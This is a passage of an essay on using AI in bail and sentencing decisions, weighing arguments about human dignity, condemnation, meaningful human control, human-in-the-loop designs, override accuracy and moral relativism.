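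He also values reciprocity, meaning that officials and citizens guide themselves by the same law and recognise each other as doing so. He takes his model from a passage in Plato about two doctors. The slave doctor prescribes by trial and error and explains nothing, while the free doctor explains the illness, learns from the patient and prescribes only once the patient agrees. Similarly, at a trial, the parties argue their case and the judge gives reasons that show she took their arguments into account.

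A language model could respond to every point in a defence lawyer's brief, which the judge with forty cases will not do. Tasioulas would say that the model responds without committing itself to anything. He supports this with the common view that machine intelligence is skill in pursuing goals set by someone else. His chapter grew out of a 2021 lecture, and that view needs more defence now that programs readily produce arguments about which goals are worth having. It may still be true, because a program can produce an argument for a goal without being committed to it.

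### Bearing the weight of a life-changing decision

Answering for a decision matters most obviously when it was wrong. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, asks what we owe people when it was right. Her argument has three premises:

1. Everyone is owed recognition respect, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect due to people simply as human moral agents.
2. When a decision will change someone's life, and the decision-maker already has duties to that person (as a judge or a doctor does), this respect requires her to grasp what the decision means for that life, endorse it and communicate it.
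3. An AI system can't do this, and a person who merely reads out its result hasn't done it.

Susienka calls the second requirement "bearing the moral weight". She concludes that handing such a decision to a machine degrades the person it concerns, even if every expert would have agreed with the machine. She thinks doing so also degrades the people who hand the decision over, by weakening their capacities.

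One objection is that a program which judges everybody treats everybody as equals. Susienka answers that it would treat us all the same without recognising any of us. Another objection is that AI systems are becoming agents themselves. She grants that they pursue goals and respond to their surroundings, but says that they lack self-consciousness, emotion and the shared vulnerability that makes compassion possible. She adds that even a machine capable of taking responsibility for a judgement might be the wrong one to take it, since it would lack the obligations that people have to one another. This last point is less secure, because a judge acquires her particular duties to a defendant when the state appoints her and assigns her the case, and it isn't obvious why only a human could acquire duties in that way.

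She also says that a defendant deserves a judgement about his own case, not a report about people like him. This is partly right, but a judge who worries about his missed court date is also generalising from other people. She can, however, ask him why he missed it and find out something that no record contains. That is a reason to listen to him, but not to ignore what usually happens with similar defendants.

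Susienka limits her argument to high-stakes decisions, probably those about liberty, health and close relationships, and she wants public debate to settle exactly where the line falls. Her argument clearly doesn't cover parking fines. The hurried judge is a harder case for her. A judge who gives the man three minutes and never looks up from the file hasn't borne the weight of the decision either, so the argument counts against her court as well as the program. Some automation may even help, because courts that let machines handle parking and minor traffic cases would have more time for bail.

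When judges have no more time to give, someone must choose between a program's decision today and an attentive judge's decision in three weeks. Susienka accepts that AI might sometimes be the best option in an imperfect world, and that people who have suffered biased treatment might prefer an AI judge. She wouldn't stop them from having one. On this view, a defendant can waive the right to a human decision. It would be a mistake to offer that choice only when the alternative is a long wait in jail, because the defendant would then be giving up the right under pressure. Susienka doesn't think that letting a human override the program solves the problem, because supervisors face pressure to accept its output and remain distant from the person affected.

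Chakravarti, a professor of government who studies juries, gives the same weight to jurors' doubts. She contrasts jurors with the AI judge in *Mercy*, a 2026 film, which gives a murder suspect a guilt score of 97.5% that he must bring down to 92% to stay alive. She objects that an AI tool deals with how much uncertainty there is, whereas jurors must also consider what kind it is. Two juries might each be about 90% sure of a defendant's guilt but have different reasons for doubt. In one, the jurors remember a witness's evidence differently, and in the other, nobody ever found out who else had a key to the house. The first jury should keep talking, while the second may have to acquit, because discussion can't supply the missing evidence.

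A program could do some of this, since statisticians already separate uncertainty that more data would reduce from uncertainty that would remain. But jurors can also be uneasy about punishing anyone at all. Chakravarti draws on the legal historian James Whitman, who traces the reasonable doubt standard to medieval Christians who feared that judgement belonged to God. Whitman suggests that requiring a unanimous verdict comforted jurors by spreading the responsibility among twelve people. This is a problem for Susienka, who thinks recognition fails when responsibility is spread so thinly that nobody acknowledges it. Jurors who have sat across a room from the defendant probably still feel responsible, while a software team probably doesn't, but the difference is one of degree.

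Chakravarti's argument also applies to fewer cases than it seems to. Most convictions in the United States follow a guilty plea, with no jury. Bail hearings and parking fines don't involve juries either. When there is a jury, jurors who want to finish quickly may not consider their doubts for long.

### Condemnation and meaningful public control

Taylor's own complaint about Judge Joe depends on what sentencing is for. The philosopher Joel Feinberg held that punishment, unlike a mere penalty such as a parking fine, expresses resentment and disapproval. When a court sends a man to prison, it tells him that he did wrong, and the length of the sentence shows how wrong. If nobody condemns him, his victim may conclude that her community doesn't take her rights seriously. Taylor thinks that the act of sentencing can express some of this condemnation, even if punishment is justified on other grounds,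 such as reducing crime.

Someone has to do the condemning, and Taylor argues that Joe, a judge who follows the advice of a program called ProTRACTOR, doesn't. We can ask Joe to justify his policy of following the program. But he never compared one burglary with another, so if one burglar gets three years and the next gets two, the difference doesn't express his opinion. Taylor claims that the sentences aren't attributable to Joe because they don't come from his own reasoning and values, which is a separate issue from whether we could blame him for a bad sentence. Joe has full legal authority and the program only advises him, so even an advisory system can remove a sentence's condemning force if the judge defers to it completely.

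Taylor looks for a remedy in the debate about autonomous weapons, where people demand "meaningful human control" because a commander's veto is worth little if she has no time or knowledge to use it. He considers three versions for sentencing:

| Principle | Who must have control | Taylor's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful judicial control | The judge in the case | Would be enough, but hard to achieve and stricter than necessary |
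| Meaningful human control | Any human being, including a private programmer | Too weak, because a private person can't condemn on the community's behalf |
| Meaningful public control | Anyone with standing to act for the political community | Necessary if the sentence is to condemn |

He uses "control" to mean both the power and the willingness to make one's own sentencing decisions and put them into effect. Judicial control is hard to achieve because the best programs may be too complex for judges to understand, and judges may trust them too much. Public control can come from judges, but also from the members of a public agency who design the sentencing program.

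Taylor's argument therefore supports human judges less than it first appears to. A public agency could decide which features of a crime deserve a longer sentence, write them into a program and use it to sentence everyone. If onlookers could understand the pattern of the sentences, the community would be condemning offenders through the agency. COMPAS would have trouble meeting this standard because it is a private firm's trade secret, though a contractor working to a strict public specification might meet it. Machine learning raises a further difficulty, because if nobody chose a model's weights, it is unclear whose condemnation they express.

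Critics reply that condemnation at this stage may be redundant, since the conviction and the prison term already express it. They also doubt that Joe fails to condemn, since he knows what the man did and can sincerely say it was wrong. Judges sentence petty thieves without indignation, and nobody supposes that those sentences are defective. These replies work well against the claim that Joe condemns nobody. They work less well on the question of degree, because although Joe can mean it when he calls the burglary wrong, he can't mean, by giving three years instead of two, that it was worse than the last one. Taylor offers no evidence on the empirical question of whether victims' self-respect depends on such differences.

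The argument passes the parking test, because on Feinberg's definition a parking fine doesn't condemn anyone. But it also leaves out bail. No court has convicted the man at the hearing, so the judge has nothing to condemn him for. The hurried judge is in Joe's position if she reads a sentence off an official grid, although the public body that wrote the grid may have done the condemning for her. Risk scores raise a separate problem, because an extra year in prison for being likely to reoffend doesn't express how wrong the crime was, whether a judge or a program adds it.

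### The standing of judges

Tamez and Symons focus on the judge rather than the defendant. They distinguish the intrinsic dignity that every human being has, which no technology can reduce, from social dignity, which comes with a role and can rise or fall. Judges have social dignity partly because they settle hard questions and give reasons for their answers. If a program supplies the answers, judges risk becoming overseers of its output. Tamez and Symons would still let AI assist judges, much as a clerk does, as long as it explains its suggestions and the judge makes the final decision.

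An obvious objection is that better sentences and fewer people in prison would justify a loss of status for judges. Tamez and Symons reply that the tools don't yet bring large enough benefits to justify that loss. This may be true of current tools, but it doesn't help if we suppose that the program decides as well as the judge. Tamez and Symons also argue that human involvement protects the dignity of the people before the court, which is close to Susienka's argument. Their more distinctive argument is that the public must respect judges if it is to accept unwelcome rulings, so the loss of status would not harm judges alone.

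That is a serious consideration for courts, but hardly for parking tickets. Human judges can also fail to show this respect. Tamez and Symons note that Richard Posner, a former federal appeals judge, retired partly because he was unhappy with how his colleagues treated people without lawyers.

### What people think of machine judges

If public respect matters, so does how people would react to an AI judge. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia ran two experiments in which members of the public read about legal proceedings before a human or an AI judge and rated how fair the procedure was. Participants rated the human proceedings as fairer. The gap narrowed when the AI judge gave the parties a hearing and when its decisions were easier to interpret, and in some comparisons an AI judge with these features was rated as fair as a human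 judge without them.

The researchers found that beliefs about a human judge's greater accuracy and thoroughness seemed to explain more of the gap than doubts about whether the parties could have their say or whether the judge understood their point of view. Tasioulas cites the psychologist Mandeep Dhami's report that offenders she worked with preferred a human judge even knowing that a human might make more mistakes. He sees some wisdom in this preference, since a fellow human being can take responsibility for judging them. But the experiments suggest that many people prefer a human judge simply because they expect better decisions, and that this preference might fade if they came to believe that the machine was accurate. Dhami's offenders are a counterexample, although hers is an informal report about people she had met. Still, they had faced real judges, while the people in the experiments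 read about an invented case and had nothing to lose.

Tiarks stresses in *The impact of algorithms on legitimacy in sentencing* that people cooperate more readily with institutions they regard as legitimate, and that authorities without legitimacy find it harder and more expensive to regulate behaviour. A court that introduced a program people distrusted could therefore lose some of the time the program saved.

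But people may accept a court's authority when they ought not to, or reject it when they ought to accept it. Suppose a program lets the man at the bail hearing speak for ten minutes, thanks him, and then makes its decision without using anything he said. If he doesn't know this, he may well rate the sham hearing as fair. A sound procedure could get low ratings just because it is unfamiliar. Opinion may also reflect disappointment with the people now in charge. Susienka cites a 2021 poll in which more than half of Europeans supported replacing some legislators with AI, and suspects that mistrust and social division partly explain the result. Most people who answer such surveys are not defendants, so a large majority could be satisfied with a court that treats a small minority badly.

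## The case for advice and the ways to divide the work

Supporters of decision support think a court can have much of what each side wants, because the two sides mostly defend different parts of the decision. A program can compare the man at the bail hearing with thousands of earlier defendants, while the judge may mainly remember the few who absconded and made the news. The program also gives the same figure for the same record every time. But the judge can ask the man why he missed his court date, and he might show her that the court posted the notice to an address he had already left. The 30% may then be a poor estimate for him, even if it is fair for men with a missed date on their records. She can lower it, decide how much risk justifies jailing an unconvicted man, make the order and take responsibility for it.

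A judge and a program that make different mistakes can correct each other, so this arrangement is more than a compromise. It also meets several of the objections to automation. The threshold isn't fixed until the details of the case are known, as Cox wanted. Someone has considered this man in particular, as Susienka and Tasioulas wanted, and if he is sentenced, the sentence can express a judge's own view of what he did.

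All of this depends on the judge being able to tell when the program is wrong. If she relies on the same arrest record as the program, she adds little. Advice may also be popular partly because it is the middle option of three, which people tend to pick.

### When the combination is worse than its parts

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) criticise how policymakers add people to automated systems. They take no side on whether machines should make decisions, partly because they disagree with each other about it. Engineers used to list what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at", in what are known as MABA-MABA lists. The three law professors say policymakers fall into the "MABA-MABA trap" when they notice something a program does badly and add a person who does it well, without asking how the two will work together. The result can combine human bias with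 mechanical rigidity.

A court can have some consistency and some attention to unusual cases, but more of one usually means less of the other. Suppose the bail court gives the same risk scores to two judges, one who detains defendants above 25% and one who detains them above 40%. Two men who both score 30% will get different orders if they appear before different judges, even though the scores are consistent. If the court forbids both judges to depart from a common threshold, the orders become consistent, but the judges can no longer take the undelivered notice into account.

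Human review can still make a large difference. Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MIDAS to detect benefit fraud. It sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often didn't check. If they didn't respond, it charged them with fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found a 93% error rate without human review and 44% with it. The reviewers may not deserve credit for the whole difference, because they may have seen different kinds of cases, and a 44% error rate would still be unacceptable in a court's detention decisions.

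### What the human is for

Over forty US government policies require some human involvement in algorithmic decisions, but policymakers rarely explain what the person is supposed to do. Crootof and colleagues identify nine possible purposes, which look like this at a bail hearing:

| Purpose | What the judge would be there to do |
|---|---|
| Correction | Notice a wrong record, an unusual circumstance or a biased score |
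| Resilience | Take over when the program breaks down |
| Justification | Give the man reasons for the order |
| Dignity | Treat him as a person and not just a set of data |
| Accountability | Answer for the order, or take the blame for it |
| Standing in | Show that the court has done something about worries over automation |
| Friction | Slow the process down |
| "Warm body" | Keep a job that a machine might otherwise take |
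| Interface | Enter his answers and explain the output to him |

Each of these purposes requires different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who gives reasons must understand how the program reached the result but doesn't need the power to change it. Someone who is there to take the blame only has to be present.

One person often serves several purposes at once, but Crootof and colleagues warn that these purposes can conflict. A judge who works quickly provides little friction, and a judge whose presence protects the man's dignity may also make the orders less accurate. They suggest that dignity and the giving of reasons might still justify a central role for human judges in sentencing, even if a program predicted reoffending better. Professionals can also defend their jobs by claiming to correct errors, even when a better program might correct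 more of them.

So a court shouldn't expect one judge to serve all nine purposes well. For example, a judge who sees one defendant at a time can't easily tell whether the program is biased and overrates the risk of a whole group. An auditor with ten thousand past cases can, but isn't able to ask a defendant about his missed court date. A court that wants both kinds of correction needs both a judge and an auditor.

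Accountability is the purpose that courts can most easily abuse. The researcher M.C. Elish calls a person who absorbs the blame for a system's failure a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Crootof and colleagues cite the USS *John McCain*, a destroyer that hit another ship in 2017, killing ten sailors. The captain had switched an error-prone navigation system to manual mode, not knowing that this removed some of its safeguards. The display showing which station was steering was too small for the helmsmen to notice. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same system.

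A judge could end up in the captain's position if the program's entry form had no field for an undelivered notice and she had three minutes to find out that the notice never arrived. Her name would be on the order, but the people who designed the form and the timetable would have had more control over the mistake. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that failures of such arrangements are often outside the human's control, and that the law should assign responsibility accordingly instead of making that person a scapegoat. Tasioulas valued judges partly because they can take responsibility for a ruling, which is a reason to give them enough time and information to do so.

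### Which parts of the decision the system touches

Once a court knows what its judges are for, it can choose which tasks to give the program. Risk-assessment tools already contribute to decisions from pretrial release to parole, and Lopes (2025) notes that some judges have also started to use generative AI. Wu (2019), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Eat the Law?*, would divide the work by type of case. Machines would handle routine matters, and judges would handle hard cases, in which the rules are unclear, contradict each other or conflict with another principle. He compares this to an airliner, which a computer flies most of the time while a pilot handles emergencies. Wu thinks courts should automate routine procedure, such as the filing of motions, and that using software for bail and sentencing is "exactly backward" because these decisions affect people's lives so much.

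However, someone has to sort the cases, and the man's case looks routine until he mentions his old address. One way around this is to let the program release defendants but allow only the judge to detain them. Suppose the judge has two hours for her 40 cases, or three minutes each. If the program releases the 24 defendants with the lowest scores, she has seven and a half minutes for each of the other 16. The program might still release someone dangerous, but nobody would be jailed without a judge hearing them first.

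A court can also divide the work within a case. In *Automating Justice*, Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues (2022) describe software that helps committees control access to people's genetic data. The software puts every request into the same form, checks the applicant's identity and converts the terms of the participants' consent into a machine-readable format. The committee then concentrates on whether the proposed research complies with those terms. Rahimzadeh and colleagues think such systems should support human decisions rather than replace them, though they helped develop this one and may be inclined to favour it. A court could similarly have a program check whether the notice arrived and calculate how long ago the missed date was.

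Even this kind of preparation can affect the result. If the program summarises the file and leaves out the sister's offer of an address, the judge may never think to ask about it.

### Facts, a score or a recommendation

The program could give the judge any of these:

- "Missed one court date two years ago; notice returned undelivered."
- "30% chance of failure on release."
- "High risk."
- "Detain."

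Each item on the list leaves more of the evaluation to the program than the one before. If the program gives only facts, the judge has to make the forecast herself, and Kleinberg's model forecast better than the judges in New York. A percentage gives her the forecast, but it's useful only if she knows what counts as a failure. "High risk" already sets part of the threshold for her, and "Detain" sets all of it. A recommendation does have one practical advantage, which is that the court can easily count how often judges depart from it.

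A program could also give the judge a conditional recommendation. On the formula for expected harm, a 30% risk favours detention only if a failure on release is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a needless detention (0.7 divided by 0.3). The program could print that ratio instead of an order. The judge would still get all the help the data can provide, and she would see the moral question that an order would hide. She might find it impossible to answer, but she would be answering it implicitly anyway whenever she used the score.

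### Whether the judge commits herself first

A judge who sees a program's recommendation to detain before she hears the case may spend the hearing looking for reasons to agree. Anchoring bias is the tendency to base later decisions on the first evidence available, however weak, and Rahimzadeh and colleagues mention some evidence that it can apply to algorithms. A court could guard against this by requiring the judge to record a provisional order before she sees any of the program's output.

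This would keep her mistakes more independent of the program's, which is what makes a second opinion worth having. It would also leave a record of how the advice affected her. If she changed a provisional order from "release" to "detain" after the program recommended detention, the court would know that the advice had changed her mind, and could check whether such changes were improvements. But the extra step takes time, and people can anchor on their own first answers too. A judge who has committed herself to releasing the man may dismiss a warning she would otherwise have taken seriously.

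AI in the loop takes this order of work further, because the program only checks the judge's finished draft. It compares the draft with the statute, and might also point out that she released 17 of the last 20 defendants with similar records but is about to detain this one. If she has a good reason for the difference, she can add it to her order. The check prompts her to reconsider and gives her some of the consistency and memory that make programs attractive, but she still weighs the case and makes the decision.

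A checker can still push judges in one direction. If it challenges 60% of releases and 10% of detentions, a tired judge will learn that ordering detention takes less time. A court would need to monitor which drafts the program flags as well as whether each flag is justified. The court would also give up most of the time it hoped to save, because the judge would do all her old work and then read the comments.

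### Who must give reasons for an override

An override is a human decision that departs from the system's recommendation. Requiring judges to give written reasons for every override protects consistency, because they can't depart from the common standard on a whim. Crootof and colleagues point out that every case differs in some way, so if judges adjust every result, the system loses the benefit of treating like cases alike. Written reasons also help the court improve the program. If judges cited undelivered notices in thirty overrides, that would suggest the program should take failed delivery into account.

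The drawback of requiring reasons only for overrides is that agreeing becomes easier than disagreeing. If an override takes ten minutes to explain and agreement takes one click, a judge with forty cases has a strong incentive to agree, whatever she thinks of the recommendation. A court could require reasons for every order, which removes the incentive but takes the most time. It could instead require reasons for every detention, whatever the program recommended. That rule seems better suited to bail, because judges would do the extra work when the defendant has most to lose, rather than when they disagree with the program.

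### Who sets the values

Supporters of advice often say the program supplies the prediction and the human supplies the values. But if each judge supplies her own values, the two courtrooms will keep their different thresholds. To remove that difference, a court has to set common values, which takes some of the weighing away from the individual judge. Some philosophers have proposed moral advisers set to each user's own values. These would make each judge's own decisions more consistent but would not bring the two courtrooms' thresholds closer together.

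Common values could come from a legislature or a public agency of the kind Taylor describes. Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, described a more direct method in 2016, called "society in the loop", a phrase he credits to the researcher Iyad Rahwan. The public would train and test the machine and audit its values, and might then accept that its decisions fairly represent their diverse views. Rahimzadeh and colleagues would give particular weight to the people a decision affects. In their field these are patients, families and communities, and at a bail hearing they would include defendants and victims.

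These groups will often disagree, and combining their answers doesn't resolve the disagreement. Suppose half the public would detain anyone whose risk is above 10%, and the other half only those above 50%. The average threshold is 30%, which nobody supports. A legislature can at least debate the question, compromise and change the law later, and voters know whom to blame.

### Meaningful human control

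All these choices affect whether people really control the outcome. Taylor borrowed the idea of meaningful human control from the debate about autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that such control requires more than being in the loop, because a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop too.

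They start from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On this theory, a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory to processes that include machines, and arrive at two necessary conditions:

- **Tracking:** the whole decision-making system, people and software together, responds to the relevant moral reasons of human beings and to the relevant facts.
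- **Tracing:** it is possible to trace the outcome back to at least one person involved in the system's design or operation who properly understands what it does and their own moral role in it.

We test for tracking by asking what would have happened if things had been different. Suppose the court wants to detain only people who are likely to run away, and it detains a man who was planning to. The order was right, but if the program recorded only "missed date: yes" and the judge asked no questions, the court would also have detained a man who missed his date because the notice never reached him. The system therefore wasn't tracking whether people were likely to run away. It must also track changes in people's reasons. If the legislature decides that caring for a sick parent should count in favour of release, the orders should change accordingly.

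Tracing can hold people responsible for an outcome they could not control at the time, because of an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash, but he is responsible for it because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. A judge with three minutes may be unable to assess a score, and the responsibility may trace back to the administrator who gave her forty cases or the officials who bought the program without testing it. Some of it may trace back to her. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that users have a duty to check in advance whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers have a duty to make such checks possible.

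Tracing gets harder when several programs pass data to one another. A police database might supply the court's records, which are then used to calculate the risk score. Gonzalez Fabre, Camacho Ibáñez and Tejedor Escobar (2020) argue in *Moral Control and Ownership in AI Systems* that such a network remains within the field of moral agency only if its inputs, processing and outputs can be traced at every point.

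The two conditions don't always favour advice over automation. The reasons that a system tracks can be those of legislators or designers, so a well-tested program that issues parking fines might meet both conditions without a person reviewing each fine. A bail court might meet neither, even if a judge is involved in every case. A system that meets both conditions can still be bad, because it could faithfully track a cruel policy. People who disagree about which moral reasons are relevant at a bail hearing will also disagree about whether the system is tracking them.

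### When overrides help

Ito suggests that people may overrule machines wrongly so often that it would make sense to prevent them from doing so in some cases. Simple arithmetic shows when this could be true. Suppose a system makes 100 two-way decisions, such as detain or release, and gets 80 of them right. A judge overrides 10. In 4 of these the system was wrong, so she corrects an error, and in the other 6 it was right, so she spoils a correct output. The number of right decisions is now

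80 + 4 − 6 = 78.

More generally, if she overrides *k* decisions and a fraction *q* of her overrides are right, the number of right decisions changes by *k*(2*q* − 1). The number increases only if more than half of her overrides are right.

The judge in the example spots errors twice as well as chance but still makes things worse, because most of the system's outputs were right to begin with. Overriding 10 decisions at random would on average have corrected 2 errors and spoiled 8 correct outputs, leaving 74 right. If she had overridden only the 5 decisions she felt surest were wrong, and been right about 3 of them, the total would have risen to 81. So a court whose judges override poorly doesn't have to ban all overrides. It might forbid overrides based on a defendant's manner but allow those based on an undelivered notice. How well real judges override is an empirical question.

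The rule that more than half of a judge's overrides must be right also depends on all errors being equally bad. Suppose the 4 errors the judge corrected were needless detentions, and the 6 she introduced were releases of people who then missed a court date. If a needless detention is twice as bad as a missed date, she prevented 8 units of harm and caused 6, so her overrides reduced harm overall even though they made the court less accurate.

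More fundamentally, we can count errors only if we know the right answers. We can find out whether a released man comes back to court by waiting to see. But when the question is whether the court ought to jail him, someone first has to decide what the right answer is. Crootof and colleagues recognise that what makes a decision "right" may vary between contexts and evaluators and may be hard to define.

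Suppose the court asks a panel of senior judges to mark the 100 decisions, and their answers produce the figures above. It then asks a second panel, whose members care more about the liberty of unconvicted people. They think the system was right in only 70 cases, and that 7 of the judge's 10 overrides were right:

| Answer key | System alone | Overrides right | After overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
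| First panel | 80 | 4 of 10 | 78 |
| Second panel | 70 | 7 of 10 | 74 |

The judge made the same orders in both rows, but she made the court worse according to the first panel and better according to the second. If the panels differ only about the threshold, more data won't resolve their disagreement.

One panel may be mistaken, but there may also be cases in which neither order is better than the other. The philosopher Ruth Chang has proposed designing AI systems to return such hard choices to people. An override in one of these cases would neither correct an error nor spoil a correct output, so it wouldn't count in the sum. The court could still ask the judge for her reasons and compare them with those she gave in similar cases, but it couldn't score her decision.

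## Whether delegation would remove the relative character of morality

The two panels that marked the judge's overrides disagreed about how much an unconvicted man's liberty is worth. One of them may simply be mistaken. A moral relativist would say instead that each panel may be right by its own moral standard, meaning the values and weights from which it judges, and that no further fact shows which standard is the true one. If morality works like that, a machine that decides every case might seem to take something away from it. The argument would go like this:

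1. A moral judgement comes from a moral standard and is correct or incorrect only relative to a standard.
2. A system that decides cases applies one standard to everyone.
3. Once the system decides, people stop judging those cases from their own standards.
4. When people stop judging from their own standards, morality loses its relative character.
5. That loss would be bad.
6. If the system only advises, people go on judging from their own standards.

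So the system should only advise.

*Artificial Intelligence as Monism* (2026) comes close to this argument but doesn't claim that morality would stop being relative. It warns that people may come to use a narrower range of moral frameworks if all information processing converges on a single algorithmic one, and it treats moral diversity as something AI governance has to accommodate. Someone who believes in one true morality could share this worry about diversity, whereas premise 4 makes sense only to a relativist.

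### What delegation holds fixed

We can write a moral judgement as

*J*(case, standard),

where the case contains all the facts and the result is "detain" or "release". If we reduce a judge's standard to her threshold, then for the man with the 30% score, *J*(this man, 25%) is "detain" and *J*(this man, 40%) is "release". Relativists think that the second slot always matters. For them, asking whether the court ought to detain him, without saying by which standard, is like asking what time it is without saying where.

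A program with a threshold of 25% calculates *J*(case, 25%) for every defendant. The cases still vary but the standard doesn't.

Applying a single standard is different from ignoring context. If a defendant's sister withdraws her offer to house him, the right order may change, but only because the case has changed. Moral realists, who think that some moral judgements are true whatever anyone's standard is, accept this kind of variation too. They can agree that it is right to jail one man but wrong to jail another on the same charge because he is his mother's only carer. A program could take account of many such details and still apply a single standard, so a court that wanted more attention to circumstances might just need a better program.

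Answers can also vary without any change of moral standard. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) found that language models consistently favoured fairness when asked what was morally right, but predicted that loyalty would play a larger part in how people behaved. The models' own decisions matched their answers about what was right. The paper concludes that machine moral reasoning depends heavily on context and perspective. That may be so, but the answers about what people would do were predictions, and their difference from the moral judgements doesn't amount to a second moral standard.

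### Three claims called relativism

Philosophers use "relativism" for at least three claims. Descriptive relativism says that people and societies judge by different standards, even when they agree on the nonmoral facts. Metaethical relativism is premise 1, a claim about what makes moral judgements correct. Normative relativism says that we ought to tolerate people who live by other standards, or at least not impose ours on them.

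Someone can hold any of these without the others. An anthropologist may record deep moral disagreement and still think that some of the societies she studies are wrong. A metaethical relativist needn't be tolerant. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, point out that relativism about moral truth is compatible with thinking some moral systems better than others. They cite Gilbert Harman, who understands a morality as an agreement among the members of a community, and David Wong, who holds that there is more than one true morality but that many candidates fail because they don't do what a morality is for, such as helping people to cooperate.

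The argument for advice moves between the three claims. It starts with metaethical relativism, but in premises 2 and 3 the machine threatens the moral variety that descriptive relativism describes, and premise 5 needs something like normative relativism to explain why anyone should mind losing that variety. A person could therefore accept the first premise and see no reason to accept the fifth.

The argument also depends on whose standard counts. If a judgement is correct relative to a society's standard, a program that applied that standard in all the society's courts would judge correctly. If the defendant's own standard counts, human judges are already getting it wrong, because they don't ask him what it is. The argument is strongest if the relevant standard belongs to whoever is making the judgement. But in that case delegation mainly takes something from judges, and defendants may not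 care much about that loss.

### Would morality stop being relative?

Fixing one threshold would make courts' decisions uniform, but whether a decision was wrong would still depend on the standard used to judge it. The order to jail the man with the 30% score would still be wrong by the standard of the judge who would have released him, even if every court in the country issued it. Similarly, British towns set their clocks by the sun until the 1840s, and Bristol was about ten minutes behind London. When the railways began running trains on London time, passengers in Bristol no longer needed to know when it was noon by the sun, but the time of day was still relative to place.

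*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion from moral anti-realism, the view that there are no moral facts independent of us. If a moral question has no right answer, the machine's answer will always be wrong by some people's standards. The paper adds that if every person had a say in which machines counted as moral, probably none would, because our views are too incompatible. So if relativism was true before the court installed the program, it is still true afterwards, and premise 4 is false.

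The premise is a little more plausible on Harman's view. If moralities are agreements, and people gave up every agreement except the one built into the program, no one would have a rival standard to judge by. But a verdict would still be correct only relative to that agreement, just as "perro" would still mean dog only by convention if everyone in the world spoke Spanish.

Delegating decisions to a machine would not make morality absolute, because the machine would still apply a particular standard, whether its own or someone else's. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, thinks the ethics of current AI systems is just an extension of their designers' ethics, and sometimes of their users'. Lu would credit a system with its own ethics only if it could work out which principles to follow, intend to act on them, and revise them when it found them inconsistent, and argues that today's language models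 don't qualify. If a future system did, it would add another standard to the existing ones. Delegation would then replace human standards with the machine's, which might be alarming but would not make the machine's standard absolute.

### Letting people supply the standard

Contrary to premise 2, a system that decides cases doesn't have to apply one standard to everyone, because a program can take the standard as an input along with the facts. Giubilini and Savulescu's proposed artificial moral advisor works this way. The software would gather information about a choice and identify the option that best fits the user's own principles. For a diner who cares about animal welfare, it would find a restaurant that serves no factory-farmed meat. For a strict utilitarian, it would consider only the expected benefits and harms. A Catholic who wasn't sure what his church's teaching implied could choose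 a version that Catholic experts had programmed. Most people have no moral theory to enter, so the software might work out rules from their answers to questions about a range of situations.

The design adapts Roderick Firth's idea of an ideal observer, which he used to try to explain what moral statements mean. The observer knows every non-moral fact, can picture them all at once, has no personal stake, feels no passion and is always consistent. Something is right if such an observer would react to it in a certain way, for example with approval. Firth's observer is absolute, in that its verdicts don't mention anybody's point of view. Giubilini and Savulescu keep the impartiality and consistency but make every verdict conditional, in the form "if these are your principles, then you ought to do this". This leaves the second slot of *J* open.

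The software was meant to advise, but a court could use the same design to decide cases. It could enter one judge's threshold of 25% and another's of 40%, then let the program issue orders in each courtroom. No human would judge the individual cases, yet a man with a 30% score would be jailed in one courtroom and released in the other. A court is unlikely to want this, because it would automate the inconsistency that people hope machines will remove. Still, the example shows that the number of standards in use depends on how the court sets up the program, whether the program advises or decides.

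Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, doubt that people have a stable standard to enter. They cite psychological evidence that people construct their moral preferences as they need them, and that the framing of a question can change their answer. Someone's values may also shift quickly after an event such as watching the video of George Floyd's murder. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* adds that people often don't recognise the values they hold. Suppose a judge says that her threshold is 25%, her last hundred orders imply 35%, and she would say 45% in the week after learning that a man she jailed was innocent. It isn't obvious which of these is her standard. This is a problem for premise 1 as well as for anyone programming her adviser. If her judgements are correct only relative to her standard, and she has no settled standard, then it is unclear which of her judgements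 are correct, with or without an artificial adviser.

Giubilini and Savulescu would limit the user's choice of moral standard, because they don't want to help psychopaths be more consistent. They propose "moral filters", chosen with the help of experts, that would stop the software from advising anyone to kill or steal. In their view, this doesn't require a theory of moral truth, since liberal societies already enforce some basic rules on people who disagree with those rules. Liu and colleagues reply that choosing the filters means favouring some moral principles over others. A filter against racial discrimination, for example, might block a user who wants to support minority-owned businesses.

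A court has a further problem, because its orders bind people other than the user. The defendant might enter a threshold of 100%, and the owner of the burgled shop might enter 5%. The program can't satisfy both, because the defendant will either be jailed or not. *Artificial Intelligence as Monism* sees this as a general dilemma, in which a system that enforces one standard will clash with legitimate moral traditions, and one that tries to accommodate them all will run into contradictions that no algorithm can resolve.

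The court could combine everyone's standards, but Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that someone would still have to make a moral choice about whose views count, how to measure them and which rule to combine them with. Suppose the public is again split between thresholds of 10% and 50%, but now only two people in five favour the lower one. The mean threshold is 34% and the median is 50%, and people's answers don't determine which the programmer should use. A man with a score of 40% goes to jail if the program uses the mean and goes home if it uses the median.

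### Courts that already apply one standard

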